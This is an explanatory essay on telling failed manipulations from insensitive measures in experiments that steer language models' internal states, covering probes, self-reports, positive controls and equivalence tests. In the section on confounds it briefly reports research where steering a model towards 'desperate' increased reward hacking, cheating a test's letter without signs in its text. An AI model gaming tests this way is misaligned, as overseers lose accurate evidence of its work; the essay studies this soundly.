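# Telling a failed manipulation from an insensitive measure in experiments on language models' internal states

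## Two explanations for a check that shows no change

Researchers who study how language models work internally often try to change something inside a model, such as an emotion-like state, a belief that the conversation is a test, or a stored fact. They then check whether the attempt worked, and sometimes the check shows no change.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a pattern of numbers representing sadness to the internal computation of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, while it read an ordinary task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, he then asked the model about its state. One wording of the question was "how do you feel right now?" The model could choose from five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Across 120 tasks, three wordings and four strengths of the pattern, it answered every time that nothing had changed.

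The model's state may not have changed. The pattern may have been too weak, in the wrong place, or unrelated to sadness in that model. In that case, the model's answer was right and the manipulation failed. Alternatively, the state may have changed without the question detecting it, either because that state can't affect what the model says or because training taught the model to deny having feelings regardless of its internal state. In that case, the manipulation worked but the measure was insensitive. Ferrara's earlier study of self-report, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), describes these explanations as two easy ways to dismiss a null result: the instrument is too blunt, or there is nothing to report.

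The experimenter should change only the manipulation if it failed, using a stronger push or a better pattern, and only the check question if the measure is insensitive. Someone who keeps raising the strength because an insensitive check shows no change will end up damaging the model, and the first change the check detects may be that damage. The interpretation of the main result also depends on which explanation is right. Suppose the steered model bargains exactly as it did before. If it was in the sad state, that is evidence that sadness doesn't affect its bargaining. Otherwise, the experiment has produced no evidence about sadness.

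### What the experimenter changes and reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 64 in Qwen2.5-32B). Each layer computes something from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to that token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

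A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer and token. An internal state is a pattern in these activations that carries some content and may affect what the model does. The term implies nothing about whether the model has experiences. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies such patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without claiming that the model feels anything.

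Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, a vector in the space of activations, which researchers usually find by subtraction. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion that the story never names. They averaged the residual stream over the stories for that emotion, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the components that also vary in emotionally neutral text. Their direction for "sad" raises the probability of words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

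A probe is any simple classifier or projection that reads a property from the activations. A direction used to measure a property is therefore also called a probe. A projection multiplies the activation vector by the direction, number by number, and adds up the products. In a toy model with three numbers per token, the sadness direction might be (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. An activation of (2, 1, 1) would then have a probe score of 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

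Researchers can also use the same direction to change the model's activations, by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs. This is called steering, or injection. Adding 1.5 times the direction turns (2, 1, 1) into (2.9, 1, 2.2) and raises the probe score to 3.5. Researchers usually state the dose relative to the normal size of the activations. The original vector has length √6, or about 2.45. If that is typical, the dose is 1.5 / 2.45, or about 0.6, which was one of the four doses in Ferrara's experiment.

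The score in this example went up by exactly the amount added, so a projection that reads the same layer and token where the steering happened confirms only that the addition took place. It doesn't show whether later layers used the addition. The probe also can't detect changes at right angles to the direction it was built from. The middle number, for example, could go from 1 to 100 without moving the score, because the direction has a zero there.

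A prompt, such as a distressing story or an instruction to answer as happily as possible, is a simpler manipulation than steering. It may well change the model's state, but it also gives the model words it can use when asked about that state. Anxiety-inducing prompts raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can answer such questionnaires from learned associations between different aspects of anxiety, whatever its inner state.

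The questionnaire is a form of self-report, in which the model answers a question about its own state in words or numbers. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, ask models to rate how happy they are right now from 0 to 9. A behavioural measure records what the model does, without asking about its feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the scale used to rank chess players. Steering with a "blissful" direction on the words describing an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with a "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

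### Manipulation checks in psychology

A manipulation check is a measurement, separate from the main outcome, of whether the manipulation changed the state it targeted. The practice comes from experimental psychology, where researchers can't set a person's anxiety to a chosen value and have to guess which situations will produce it. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, quote Leon Festinger's early warning that it is "rarely safe to assume beforehand" that a manipulation will succeed. They also describe how Stanley Schachter used a check in his work on whether anxious people seek company. A stern experimenter in a white coat told participants they would receive electric shocks. The participants immediately filled in an anxiety scale, then said whether they would rather wait alone or with others.

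The threat raised anxiety in the first experiment but worked less well in the follow-ups. In some of those, Schachter regrouped the participants by how anxious they said they were and found a relationship between anxiety and wanting company that the original groups had not shown. Using the check this way produced a result despite the weak manipulation, but only a correlation, since people who say they are anxious may differ from the rest in other ways.

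Hauser and colleagues found a manipulation check in 204 of 614 articles from five psychology journals. In 88% of those, the check was a verbal question that always came at the same point in the procedure. Researchers use the same design when they ask a language model once, at the end, how it feels.

### Three links that can break

An experiment with a manipulation check involves three causal links: the manipulation has to change the state, the state has to affect the check, and the state may affect the main outcome. The experimenter usually wants to learn about the third link and needs the first two in order to test it. A check that shows no change suggests that the manipulation didn't change the state or that the check isn't sensitive to the state, but it doesn't show which.

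A check can miss a change in state even if its question is well worded. Hauser and colleagues warn that when a check at the end of a study shows nothing, the mental state may have been present when it mattered but passed before the check. Language models may be more prone to this than people. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, and they found no lasting mood in the activations, although their method could have missed one. The check can also change the state it is meant to measure. Naming a feeling changes people's physiological responses, and Martorell and Bianchi found that asking a model for a rating shifts the state their probes measure.

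*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether the manipulation or the measure failed. The researchers steered small models towards six emotions, had them play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and report that the models' decisions shifted. As a check, they asked Qwen2.5 models to pick their current emotion from seven labels while steering one layer at a time. At a strength of 1, "sadness" beat the other labels at none of the 88 layers they tried, while "anger" did so at 20 of them.

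The check tested a weaker manipulation than the one that moved the decisions, because in the games Lin and colleagues steered the middle third of the layers all at once, at strengths of 0.6 to 1.5. Sadness steering may therefore have worked in the games despite the zero in the check. The question can produce the answer "sadness", which won at 8 layers at a strength of 4 and at 17 layers at a strength of 80. But these results are weak evidence that the question detects the model's state, because strong steering could produce the label directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a model that, when stimulation drives it to say "love", answers that it is thinking about love but doesn't recognize its state until it has said the word. To interpret a zero at strength 1, the experimenter would need a positive control, a case where the effect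 is certainly present. Claiming that no important change occurred would require an equivalence test.

A check that does show a change can also be explained in two ways. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), describing a tool to the models in terms of relief ("clears internal buffers") changed their self-reports, although the wording was irrelevant to the task. The description may have left the models' internal state unchanged, in which case the reports are unfaithful. Or it may have changed that state, as a placebo can, in which case the reports are accurate.

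### When something else changes

A third possibility is that the manipulation changed something other than the intended state. Hauser and colleagues give the example of a heart-rending film that makes participants sad and also hostile towards the experimenter for showing it. A check that measures only sadness will not detect the hostility, which may drive the outcome.

Steering has the same problem. When Ferrara steered a model with a direction for pain, its writing turned self-critical and never mentioned physical pain. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that steered models become somewhat more likely to agree with odd claims in general. At the layer where the effect peaked, they said yes to absurd, unrelated questions in 12% to 16% of trials. If the check is a yes-or-no question about an altered state, some of the yes answers will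 come from this tendency and won't be evidence about sadness.

A direction may also never have represented the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude towards "desperate" increased reward hacking, in which a model cheats to satisfy the letter of a test, while its text showed no sign of desperation. This would be explained if the tone of the text were an insensitive measure. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) instead proposes that the direction tracks a type of situation, in which an agent is running out of options, and resembles an emotion only because people describe such situations in emotional language. Stories about desperate characters are mostly about characters with no way out, so a subtraction between sets of stories would pick up both the emotion and the situation.

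Peiris argues that if desperation were driving the cheating, amplifying it should have made the text visibly desperate. This is the weak step in the argument, because it assumes that tone is a sensitive measure of desperation, and that is what is in doubt. The confound in the stories doesn't depend on this assumption, though, and steering harder along the same direction wouldn't remove it.

### Why language models are unusual subjects

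Psychologists have few ways to tell these possibilities apart. Hauser and colleagues say the only way to learn whether a check interfered with an experiment is to run the experiment with and without it, and with people that requires different participants or a second occasion. They recommend measures that the participant can't notice. Reading a language model's activations is such a measure, because the experimenter can record them at every layer and token without adding any text to the conversation.

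The experimenter can also replay the same context with steering on and with it off, so that nothing else differs. Martorell and Bianchi similarly generated 800 ten-turn conversations once and reused them in all their experiments. After each turn, they asked the model the rating question, recorded its answer, and left both out of the context for later turns.

Ferrara points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that an experimenter cannot directly set a specific internal representation in a human participant and ask about it, and has to use a stimulus instead. Steering imposes the internal event directly on a language model, at a known place and with a known size. Lindsey used steering because conversation alone cannot distinguish a model that consults its own state from one that makes up a plausible answer. He injected known concepts and compared the models' answers with those from trials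 without an injection. The best-performing models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the layer and injection strength that worked best.

In these cases, the experimenter knows which vector went into the network but not what the rest of the network does with it. Ferrara cites what interpretability researchers call the Hydra effect, in which a model compensates elsewhere in its computation after someone disables one component, so an intervention can be strong where it is applied but have little effect on the output.

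## What makes a null result informative

A check that shows no change is evidence of a failed manipulation only if the check would probably have detected a successful one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of failure after such a result, based on the probability of failure estimated beforehand, the check's sensitivity (the probability that it registers a change of a given size when there is one), and its false-positive rate (the probability that it registers a change when there is none).

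Suppose success and failure seemed equally likely, and the false-positive rate is 5%. After a failed manipulation, the check shows no change with probability 0.95. If the manipulation worked and the sensitivity is 0.30, the check misses the change with probability 0.70. Given the null, the probability that the manipulation failed is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.95 / 1.65 ≈ 0.58

The experimenter's estimate started at 0.50, so the null result has changed it very little. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the check misses a real change only 5% of the time, and the same calculation gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95.

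With the weak check, a null is 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36 times as likely after a failed manipulation as after a successful one. With the strong check, it is 19 times as likely. Multiplying the prior odds of failure by this ratio gives the new odds. If earlier studies make success 80% likely, a null from the weak check raises the probability of failure from 20% to 25%, and a null from the strong check raises it to 83%.

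Sham runs, which use the same questions and procedure without the manipulation, give an estimate of the false-positive rate. Sensitivity is harder to estimate. It depends on the size of the change, the number of runs, the read-out position and whether the check responds to the state at all.

### Noise shrinks the effect

Some of the variation in any score is noise. A model's rating of its own happiness may shift with the wording of the preceding task even when the state of interest stays the same. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Noise doesn't change the average difference between steered and unsteered runs, but it spreads the scores out, and researchers usually express an effect as the difference in averages divided by that spread. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the resulting formula for two groups:

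observed effect = true effect × √reliability

If a true effect is 0.5 standard deviations and the check has a reliability of 0.36, the effect appears as 0.3, because it is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, 0.6. To detect an effect of size d with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 15.7 / d² runs per group. That is about 63 runs per group for an effect of 0.5 and about 174 for an effect of 0.3.

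If an experimenter ignores the noise and stops at 63 runs per group, the experiment has a sensitivity of about 0.39 instead of the planned 0.80. By the calculation above, the probability of failure after a null result is then 0.61, although the experimenter believes it is 0.83.

The formula describes the average result. *We need to talk about reliability* points out that noise also makes estimates vary more from study to study, especially in small samples, so some small studies will overstate the effect. In the simulations in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, splitting people into groups by an unreliable score shrank the observed difference further. An experimenter who switches steering on and off avoids this extra shrinkage because they know which group each run belongs to. Regrouping the runs by what the model said about itself, as Schachter regrouped his participants, would reintroduce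 it.

A check with low reliability can still detect a shift in the average. *Reliability and statistical power* warns that reliability plays different roles in correlations and in comparisons of averages. If a model's state barely varies across the test contexts, reliability will be low even if the check has hardly any noise. The formula still holds, because this small variation also makes the true standardized effect large.

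### Positive controls and assay sensitivity

A question about feelings can be perfectly reliable without responding to the state that steering produces, because a model that always denies having feelings gives the same answer every time. To find out whether it responds, the experimenter has to test the question on a positive control, a case where the state is known to be present.

Drug trials have a formal version of this requirement. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. When a new drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't have shown that it does. The guideline recommends a trial with three groups, one given the placebo,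 one the new drug, and one a drug already known to be effective. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the null result is due to the new drug rather than the trial. If neither does, the trial can't show whether the new drug works.

The third group matters in conditions such as depression and anxiety, where, according to the guideline, effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo even in well-controlled trials. The guideline allows earlier trials to replace the third group only if they reliably detected the known drug's effect and had a similar design, including similar patients, doses, outcomes and timing. By that standard, a question's success in detecting sadness in one model after a sad story is weak support for using it on another model under steering.

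For language models, the three groups would be untouched runs, runs with the manipulation, and runs in which the state is certainly present, all with the same question and read-out position. The third group is hard to find. *Qualichem In Vivo* describes a similar problem in toxicology. It quotes the European Food Safety Authority's objection that, without a positive control, nobody could know whether a study of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that weakly imitates oestrogen, would have picked up a real effect. The authority also conceded that toxicologists had no generally accepted reference compound to use as a positive control.

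Researchers have no accepted reference case for an emotion-like state in a language model. Telling the model to answer "sadness" tests only whether it can choose that option and whether the software records it. Giving it a tragic story tests more, but the model can answer from the story's words. A copy of the model fine-tuned to report the manipulation shows that the procedure can register a correct report, but the original model may be unable to produce one.

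### Controls that are too strong

A positive control supports a null result only if its effect is about as weak as the one the experimenter is looking for. With 20 runs in each group, an experiment will almost always detect an effect of 2 standard deviations, but it will detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations only about 15% of the time. Even if the experiment passes a control with the stronger effect, a null result when looking for the weaker one raises the probability that the manipulation failed only from 0.50 to 0.53.

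Toxicologists argued over this point in the case of bisphenol A. Myers and colleagues (2009), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, criticised a mouse study that had found no effect at low doses. Its positive control, estradiol, had an effect only at a high dose. They concluded that the laboratory's mice were relatively insensitive to oestrogens and so unsuitable for studying low doses of bisphenol A, a weaker oestrogen. *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, a reply defending the study, disputes these criticisms. Myers and colleagues had also called the rats in a related study insensitive, but the reply cites a government programme that had detected oestrogenic effects in low-dose studies of the same strain.

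A later pair of American government studies tested low and high doses of bisphenol A alongside a synthetic oestrogen. According to *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors*, the oestrogen had clear effects, and so did very high doses of bisphenol A in the shorter study, but low doses had no consistent effect on the outcomes sensitive to oestrogen. Scientists still dispute how to interpret these studies, but testing several doses shows roughly where a measure starts to respond. Experimenters can likewise look for the weakest steering at which the check responds, provided that stronger steering doesn't simply push the model into saying the expected word.

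In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a positive control to decide whether a null result was informative. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model, read descriptions of branching routes and chose one of two first moves. Sion tested whether the activations just before the answer carried information about the route the model had not chosen. The descriptions came in pairs that differed by a small swap, which changed which of two places on that route led to a reward. A probe had to identify the right place, and did so 47.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In the control task, the probe had to identify the first place on the chosen route from twelve candidates. It scored 39.9%, below the pass mark of 80% that Sion had set, so Sion classed the null as inconclusive.

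Sion then added 3,000 descriptions and chose a better layer using only the control task. Choosing the layer that worked best for the unchosen route would have made a lucky success more likely. The control score rose to 88.6%, and the probe identified the right place on the unchosen route 52.1% of the time (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%). This null is informative about that probe at that read-out position, but it does not rule out a small effect. Sion estimated that a further test with about 600 sets of descriptions would have a power of only about 0.35 to detect a true advantage of 2 percentage points. A null from that test would have raised the probability of no effect from 0.50 to about 0.6, and Sion decided not to run it.

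### Floor and ceiling effects

A check can also miss a change because the scores are already at one end of the scale. If an unmanipulated model rates its happiness at 9 out of 9, no manipulation can raise the rating. This is called a ceiling effect, and the same problem at the bottom of the scale is a floor effect. The FDA guideline describes a similar problem in drug trials whose patients tend to recover without treatment, which leaves little room for the drug to help them.

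Multiple-choice questions about internal states are prone to floor effects. Suppose an unsteered model assigns a probability of 90% to "nothing has changed" and 1% to "sadness", and steering changes these to 70% and 20%. If the software always takes the most probable option, it records "nothing has changed" both times. Recording the probabilities would show the effect of steering, which repeated runs would still miss.

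In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara found that a model's confidence ratings partly reflected a manipulation that its one-word answers did not. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer about whether its computation had changed in every run that he could score, whether or not he had altered anything. Its stated confidence in that answer varied, and tended to be lower after an alteration. Using confidence to pick the altered run from a pair would succeed 64.7% of the time, counting ties as half, against 50% for guessing.

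A positive control can mislead when its result is at the ceiling. *Negative and positive control ranges in the bacterial reverse mutation test*, a comparison of laboratories that test whether chemicals cause mutations, recommends control doses on the rising part of the dose-response curve. On the flat part at the top, the test can lose some sensitivity without any visible drop in the control's result. Similarly, a steering dose that makes a model report sadness in every run can't be used to detect that a new version of the question is half as sensitive as the old one.

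### Showing that an effect is small

A check that passes its positive control can support a claim that the effect is small, but the experimenter has to say how small. Reporting "no significant difference" isn't enough, since a small or noisy experiment will often miss a large effect.

The calculation is simplest when the effect never appears. Suppose a steered model chooses "sadness" in none of 120 runs. If the true rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^120, which equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/120), or about 2.5%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no cases would be below 5%, so 2.5% is a one-sided 95% upper bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut for surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. For more than 30 patients, the bound is roughly 3 / n, which also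 gives 2.5% here. According to GraphPad's *the meaning of 95 confidence when the numerator is zero*, standard software may compute a limit with 97.5% confidence instead, because it reserves half of the 5% for rates below zero. With 120 runs, that limit is 3.0%.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. If the 120 tasks are so similar that they carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the upper bound rises to about 14%. The bound also applies only to how often the model says "sadness", because a model that has learned never to use the word would produce 0 out of 120 in any state.

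To test whether an effect on ratings or other averages is smaller than a stated bound, researchers use an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains one method, called two one-sided tests. The experimenter first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, which sets a positive and a negative bound. They then test whether the data rule out an effect at or above the positive bound, and whether the data rule out one at or below the negative bound. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the effect is small enough to ignore for the stated purpose. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two bounds.

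Lakens's example is a replication of a study in which seeing organic food had made people judge others more harshly. In the replication, the 95 people in the control group gave an average rating of 5.25 on a 7-point scale, and the 89 who had seen organic food gave 5.22. The bounds were ±0.384 points. The difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.132, so it lies (0.03 + 0.384) / 0.132 = 3.1 standard errors above the lower bound and 2.7 below the upper one. Both tests are significant, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.19 to 0.25.

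An equivalence test combined with an ordinary significance test has four possible results. The effect may be equivalent to zero and not significantly different from it, as in this replication, or significantly different and not equivalent. It may be both equivalent and significantly different, which is common when thousands of model runs make a trivial difference statistically significant. If it is neither, the experiment is inconclusive and needs more data. Ferrara used an equivalence test to bound how well models' reports separated altered from unaltered runs. Lakens calculates that, when the true effect is zero, 80% power requires 191 observations per group for bounds of 0.3 standard deviations and 1,713 for bounds of 0.1.

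An equivalence test puts bounds on how much the score changed, so an insensitive measure passes it easily. If a model gives the same answer in every run, the average difference is exactly zero, which lies inside any equivalence bounds. Noise has a similar but milder effect. With a reliability of 0.36, ruling out observed effects above 0.3 rules out only true effects above 0.5.

Under the FDA guideline, a trial that tries to show that a new drug is no worse than a known one must choose a margin no larger than the smallest effect the known drug reliably has. Otherwise a useless drug could fall within the margin. Similarly, if a distressing story used as the control reliably lowers a model's happiness rating by 1 point, a margin of 2 points in either direction would be too wide, because the manipulation could lower the rating just as much and the result would still count as no change.

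Careless work also favours a finding of equivalence. Researchers who hope to find a difference have a reason to remove errors that would hide it, but according to the guideline, this incentive is much weaker when they hope to find none. For example, steering code that never runs gives a perfect null, and a positive control that uses the same code would expose the mistake.

### Circular checks

Some checks are certain to register the manipulation, whether or not it changed the state. The sadness probe in the earlier toy example was one of these, because it projected activations onto the same direction that steering had added. Its score would have risen just as reliably if steering and the probe had both used a random direction that represents nothing in the model.

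If an experimenter adds a sadness direction to a model's activations and then measures it with a probe along the same direction, the probe is certain to register a change whether or not the model entered a sad state. The likelihood ratio is 1, so an experimenter who gave the sad state a probability of 0.50 before the check should still give it 0.50 afterward. Removing a direction causes a similar problem, because a probe along that direction must then read zero. Researchers who remove information can avoid this by using separate validation probes.

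Reading from a later layer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the added vector stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it. Even a probe built from different texts may overlap with the steering direction. If both directions have length 1 and the projection of one onto the other is 0.4, adding α times the steering direction raises the score by 0.4α even if later layers don't respond to it. The experimenter should calculate this amount and compare it with the measured change, because only a difference between the two shows that later layers responded.

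In Ferrara's experiments, a trained probe at layer 16, where he altered the activations, told altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75.0% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The trace it detected might have faded before the model could report it. He kept the alteration at layer 16 and read from layers 20 and 24, where probes made no errors on 48 test examples from either model. The information had therefore survived to those layers, and the improvement in Mistral suggests that later layers did more than pass it along. But these probes learned to detect altered activations, not to recognize an emotion or a belief.

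The design of a task can also reveal the answer. In an early version of Sion's experiment, the second step of the routes had only two possible places, one on the chosen route and one on the other. A probe could recognize the chosen place and identify the other by elimination. A control that did this was right on 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for the probe meant to read the unchosen route.

### Independent and repeated checks

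Several nulls are stronger evidence than one only if the checks could have missed a successful manipulation for different reasons. Suppose three checks each have a sensitivity of 0.30 and a false-positive rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. Three nulls raise the probability that the manipulation failed from 0.50 to 0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.70³), or about 0.71. It would take ten nulls from such checks to match one null from a check with a sensitivity of 0.95.

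Now suppose the 0.30 is the chance that the model can put this state into words at all. If it can't, all three wordings of the question will miss the state, so the probability stays at about 0.58 however many wordings the experimenter tries.

Repeating a measurement reduces random noise, so averaging four readings with independent noise raises reliability from 0.36 to 0.69. But repetition can't make a question detect a state that doesn't affect the answer. That requires another kind of measure, such as the model's choices between activities or a probe that does more than detect the steering itself. Both may still work in a model trained to deny having feelings. Measures that look different can still share a weakness. For example, a self-report and a rating of the tone of the model's writing both depend on the state appearing in its text.

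How to interpret a check that shows no change depends on whether independent, non-circular evidence shows that the state changed, and whether the check has detected a known change of about the expected size in a positive control.

| Does independent evidence show a change? | Has the check passed a positive control? | What the null supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The manipulation changed something, but not in a way that reached this check. The state may not affect the check in this setting, or the other evidence may reflect a different change. |
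| Yes | No | The manipulation probably worked, and the check may be insensitive. The experimenter should repair or replace the check and keep the manipulation. |
| No | Yes | The manipulation probably failed to produce a change as large as the control's. The experimenter should revise the manipulation. Smaller changes remain possible. |
| No | No | The null can't separate a failed manipulation from an insensitive check. The experimenter should test the check on a known case before changing the manipulation. |

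## Where and when to measure: studies that vary the placement of the check

A measure that has passed a positive control can still miss a state if the experimenter takes the reading at the wrong moment. In studies of people, experimenters usually choose whether to ask before or after the main outcome. When they study a language model, they also choose the token and the layer, and can try several of each on the same run.

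### Asking people before or after the outcome

A question placed between the manipulation and the outcome can change the outcome. Hauser and colleagues describe an experiment by Keltner, Locke and Audrain in which inducing sorrow made people less satisfied with their lives. The drop disappeared when participants described their feelings first. Keltner and his co-authors argued that describing the feeling tied it to the experiment, so people no longer took it as a sign of how their lives were going. A check can also produce an effect. Kühnen examined experiments in which the ease of recalling something sways a later judgement, and found the effect only when participants rated the ease of recall before the judgement.

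Asking about the manipulated state after measuring the outcome avoids this, but the outcome can then change the answer. Someone who has punished a person who annoyed them may no longer feel hostile, or may not remember how they felt and infer from the punishment that they were angry. A late check can therefore miss a manipulation that worked or appear to confirm one that failed.

Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, describe the same dilemma and conclude that checks add little to a study's validity wherever they are placed. Suppose a likeable speaker persuades people more than an unlikeable one, and a check confirms that people liked her more. She may also have seemed to have higher status, and the check can't show whether liking or status persuaded them. If the check shows no difference in liking, the question may have been a poor measure.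 Sigall and Mills (1998) had allowed one exception, which is that when the manipulation has no effect on the outcome, a successful check may show that the manipulation at least worked. Fayant and colleagues reply that the check could have detected something that merely accompanies the state, and they consider the benefit small.

They also worry that checks give researchers false confidence, but their own survey is weak evidence for this. At a 2016 conference, 101 social psychologists read a summary of an experiment, and half of the summaries mentioned a successful check. Readers of those summaries rated their certainty in the conclusion at 5.12 out of 10, against 4.53 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of those whose summary had no check, 71% thought adding one would justify the conclusion, while only 40% of those who read about a successful check thought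 it did.

The benefit of a check is larger in steering experiments, because unchanged bargaining is evidence about sadness only if the steering worked. The objection that a check may respond to something else still applies.

Kane and Barabas (2019), in *No Harm in Checking*, found much less interference. In four replications, the effect of the treatment varied little with the placement of a factual check, which asks what the experimental material said.

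These findings are compatible because the questions differ. A participant can say which policy an article described without examining or naming a feeling, and the correct answer is the same before and after the outcome is measured. A question about sorrow directs attention to the state under study, and that state may fade. The factual check is safer partly because it measures less. It shows that someone took in a sad story, but they may not have been saddened by it. A language model can likewise report who died in a story whether or not its emotion-like state changed.

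Questions that don't mention feelings can also interfere. Hauser and Schwarz used an attention check, a question whose long text hides an instruction to ignore the obvious answer. People who passed it spent more time on later reasoning problems and answered them more reflectively. Such a check would be a poor choice in a study of careful reasoning, though it might be harmless in a study of sadness.

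### Varying the order or using a separate sample

One remedy is to vary whether the check comes before or after the outcome, or to leave it out for some participants. The full version has four groups, with or without the manipulation and with or without the check. If the manipulation has the same effect on the outcome with and without the check, the check didn't interfere. Hauser and colleagues note that researchers rarely use this design, which needs a large sample because it compares two effects.

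In a well-known experiment, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. A replication across many laboratories did not find this effect, but it had added a manipulation check and a video camera to verify that participants followed the instructions. Noah, Schul and Mayo then ran the study with and without the camera. They found the effect only without it, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant by the conventional standard. Researchers still disagree about whether the camera caused the replication to fail.

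Hauser and colleagues prefer to test the manipulation beforehand on a separate sample, so that only the pilot participants answer the question about their feelings. The two samples must be similar and tested close together in time, because a film that frightened people twenty years ago may not frighten them now. For a language model, this means piloting the steering on the same version of the model, at the same dose and with similar tasks. A pilot shows only that the manipulation works on average, so it can't identify the runs in which the manipulation failed.

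### Dropping participants who fail

Researchers who have a check for every participant may want to drop those who fail it. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko found that over 30% of their participants failed an attention check and that the treatment affected only those who passed. They recommended excluding those who failed to increase statistical power. Exclusion is fairly safe when the check comes before the treatment, because the treatment can't have influenced who passes, so random assignment still makes the remaining groups comparable.

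If the check comes after the treatment, excluding participants who fail it can create a false effect. Suppose half of all people are easily saddened. They donate 6 dollars on average, the rest donate 4, and a sad film has no influence on anyone's donation. In the film group, only the easily saddened report feeling sad, so only they pass the check, and their average is 6 dollars. Everyone in the control group passes by not reporting sadness, and their average is 5 dollars. The film appears to raise donations by a dollar, and a larger sample won't correct the mistake. A factual check can cause the same bias if the treatment text is harder to follow than the control text.

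The same thing happens if an experimenter keeps only the steered runs in which a model reports sadness and compares them with all the unsteered runs. Some tasks tend to produce gloomy answers, and the selection would favour them. Also dropping the unsteered run for each task whose steered run was dropped removes that imbalance, but the result applies only to the tasks that remain. Keeping every run gives the effect of steering as the experimenter applied it, including the runs where it did little.

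### Four read-out positions in one conversation

Martorell and Bianchi compared readings taken before and after a question about a language model's state. They used eight open-weight models (three Llama, four Gemma and one Qwen) with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Sixty of the topics were everyday ones, such as meal planning, and the other 40, such as a rejected job application, were chosen to bring out particular states.

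The researchers built probes for four states: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). To build the wellbeing probe, they had the model answer 20 neutral questions twice, once instructed to be sad and once instructed to be happy. They subtracted one set of average activations from the other and divided each coordinate of the result by its variance. Without the division, a single coordinate with enormous variance would have dominated the probe's direction in the Gemma models.

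At each turn of the conversation, they also asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9. They recorded the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than the digit it wrote. In one conversation the model wrote "5" and the weighted rating was 5.29. Using the weighted rating partly avoids floor and ceiling effects.

They took the probe readings at four positions.

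| Position | Where the probe reads | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Average over the model's response, before any question | The state that the rating should report |
| Start | The token that opens that same response | A single-token reading before the question |
| Post | The token that opens the answer to the rating question | A reading at the point where the model produces the number |
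| Next | The token that opens the model's next response in the original conversation | A reading like Post, but after an ordinary user message |

Before comparing the positions, Martorell and Bianchi tested the probes without using the ratings. They steered each model in both directions along each probe, and another model judged which of the two responses sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. The judge was right in 63% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and state, with a median of 82%. In a second test, they told the models to respond "in the happiest way possible", or gave the corresponding instruction for another state, then deleted the instruction and measured the probe scores over the response. The scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly in 31.

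The tests show that the probes register the emotional tone of a response, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that the probes measure a state separate from that tone. The paper reports only probe scores for the instructed responses. Asking for a rating after those responses would have given the rating question a positive control too.

### Ratings before and after the question

The ratings barely followed the probe scores at Prior. Over ten turns, the average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus went up while the probe scores for the same states went down. To remove this drift, Martorell and Bianchi adjusted for turn number and estimated how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe score is one standard deviation higher. Averaged across models, this estimate ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 at Prior and from 0.09 to 0.33 at Post, depending on the state.

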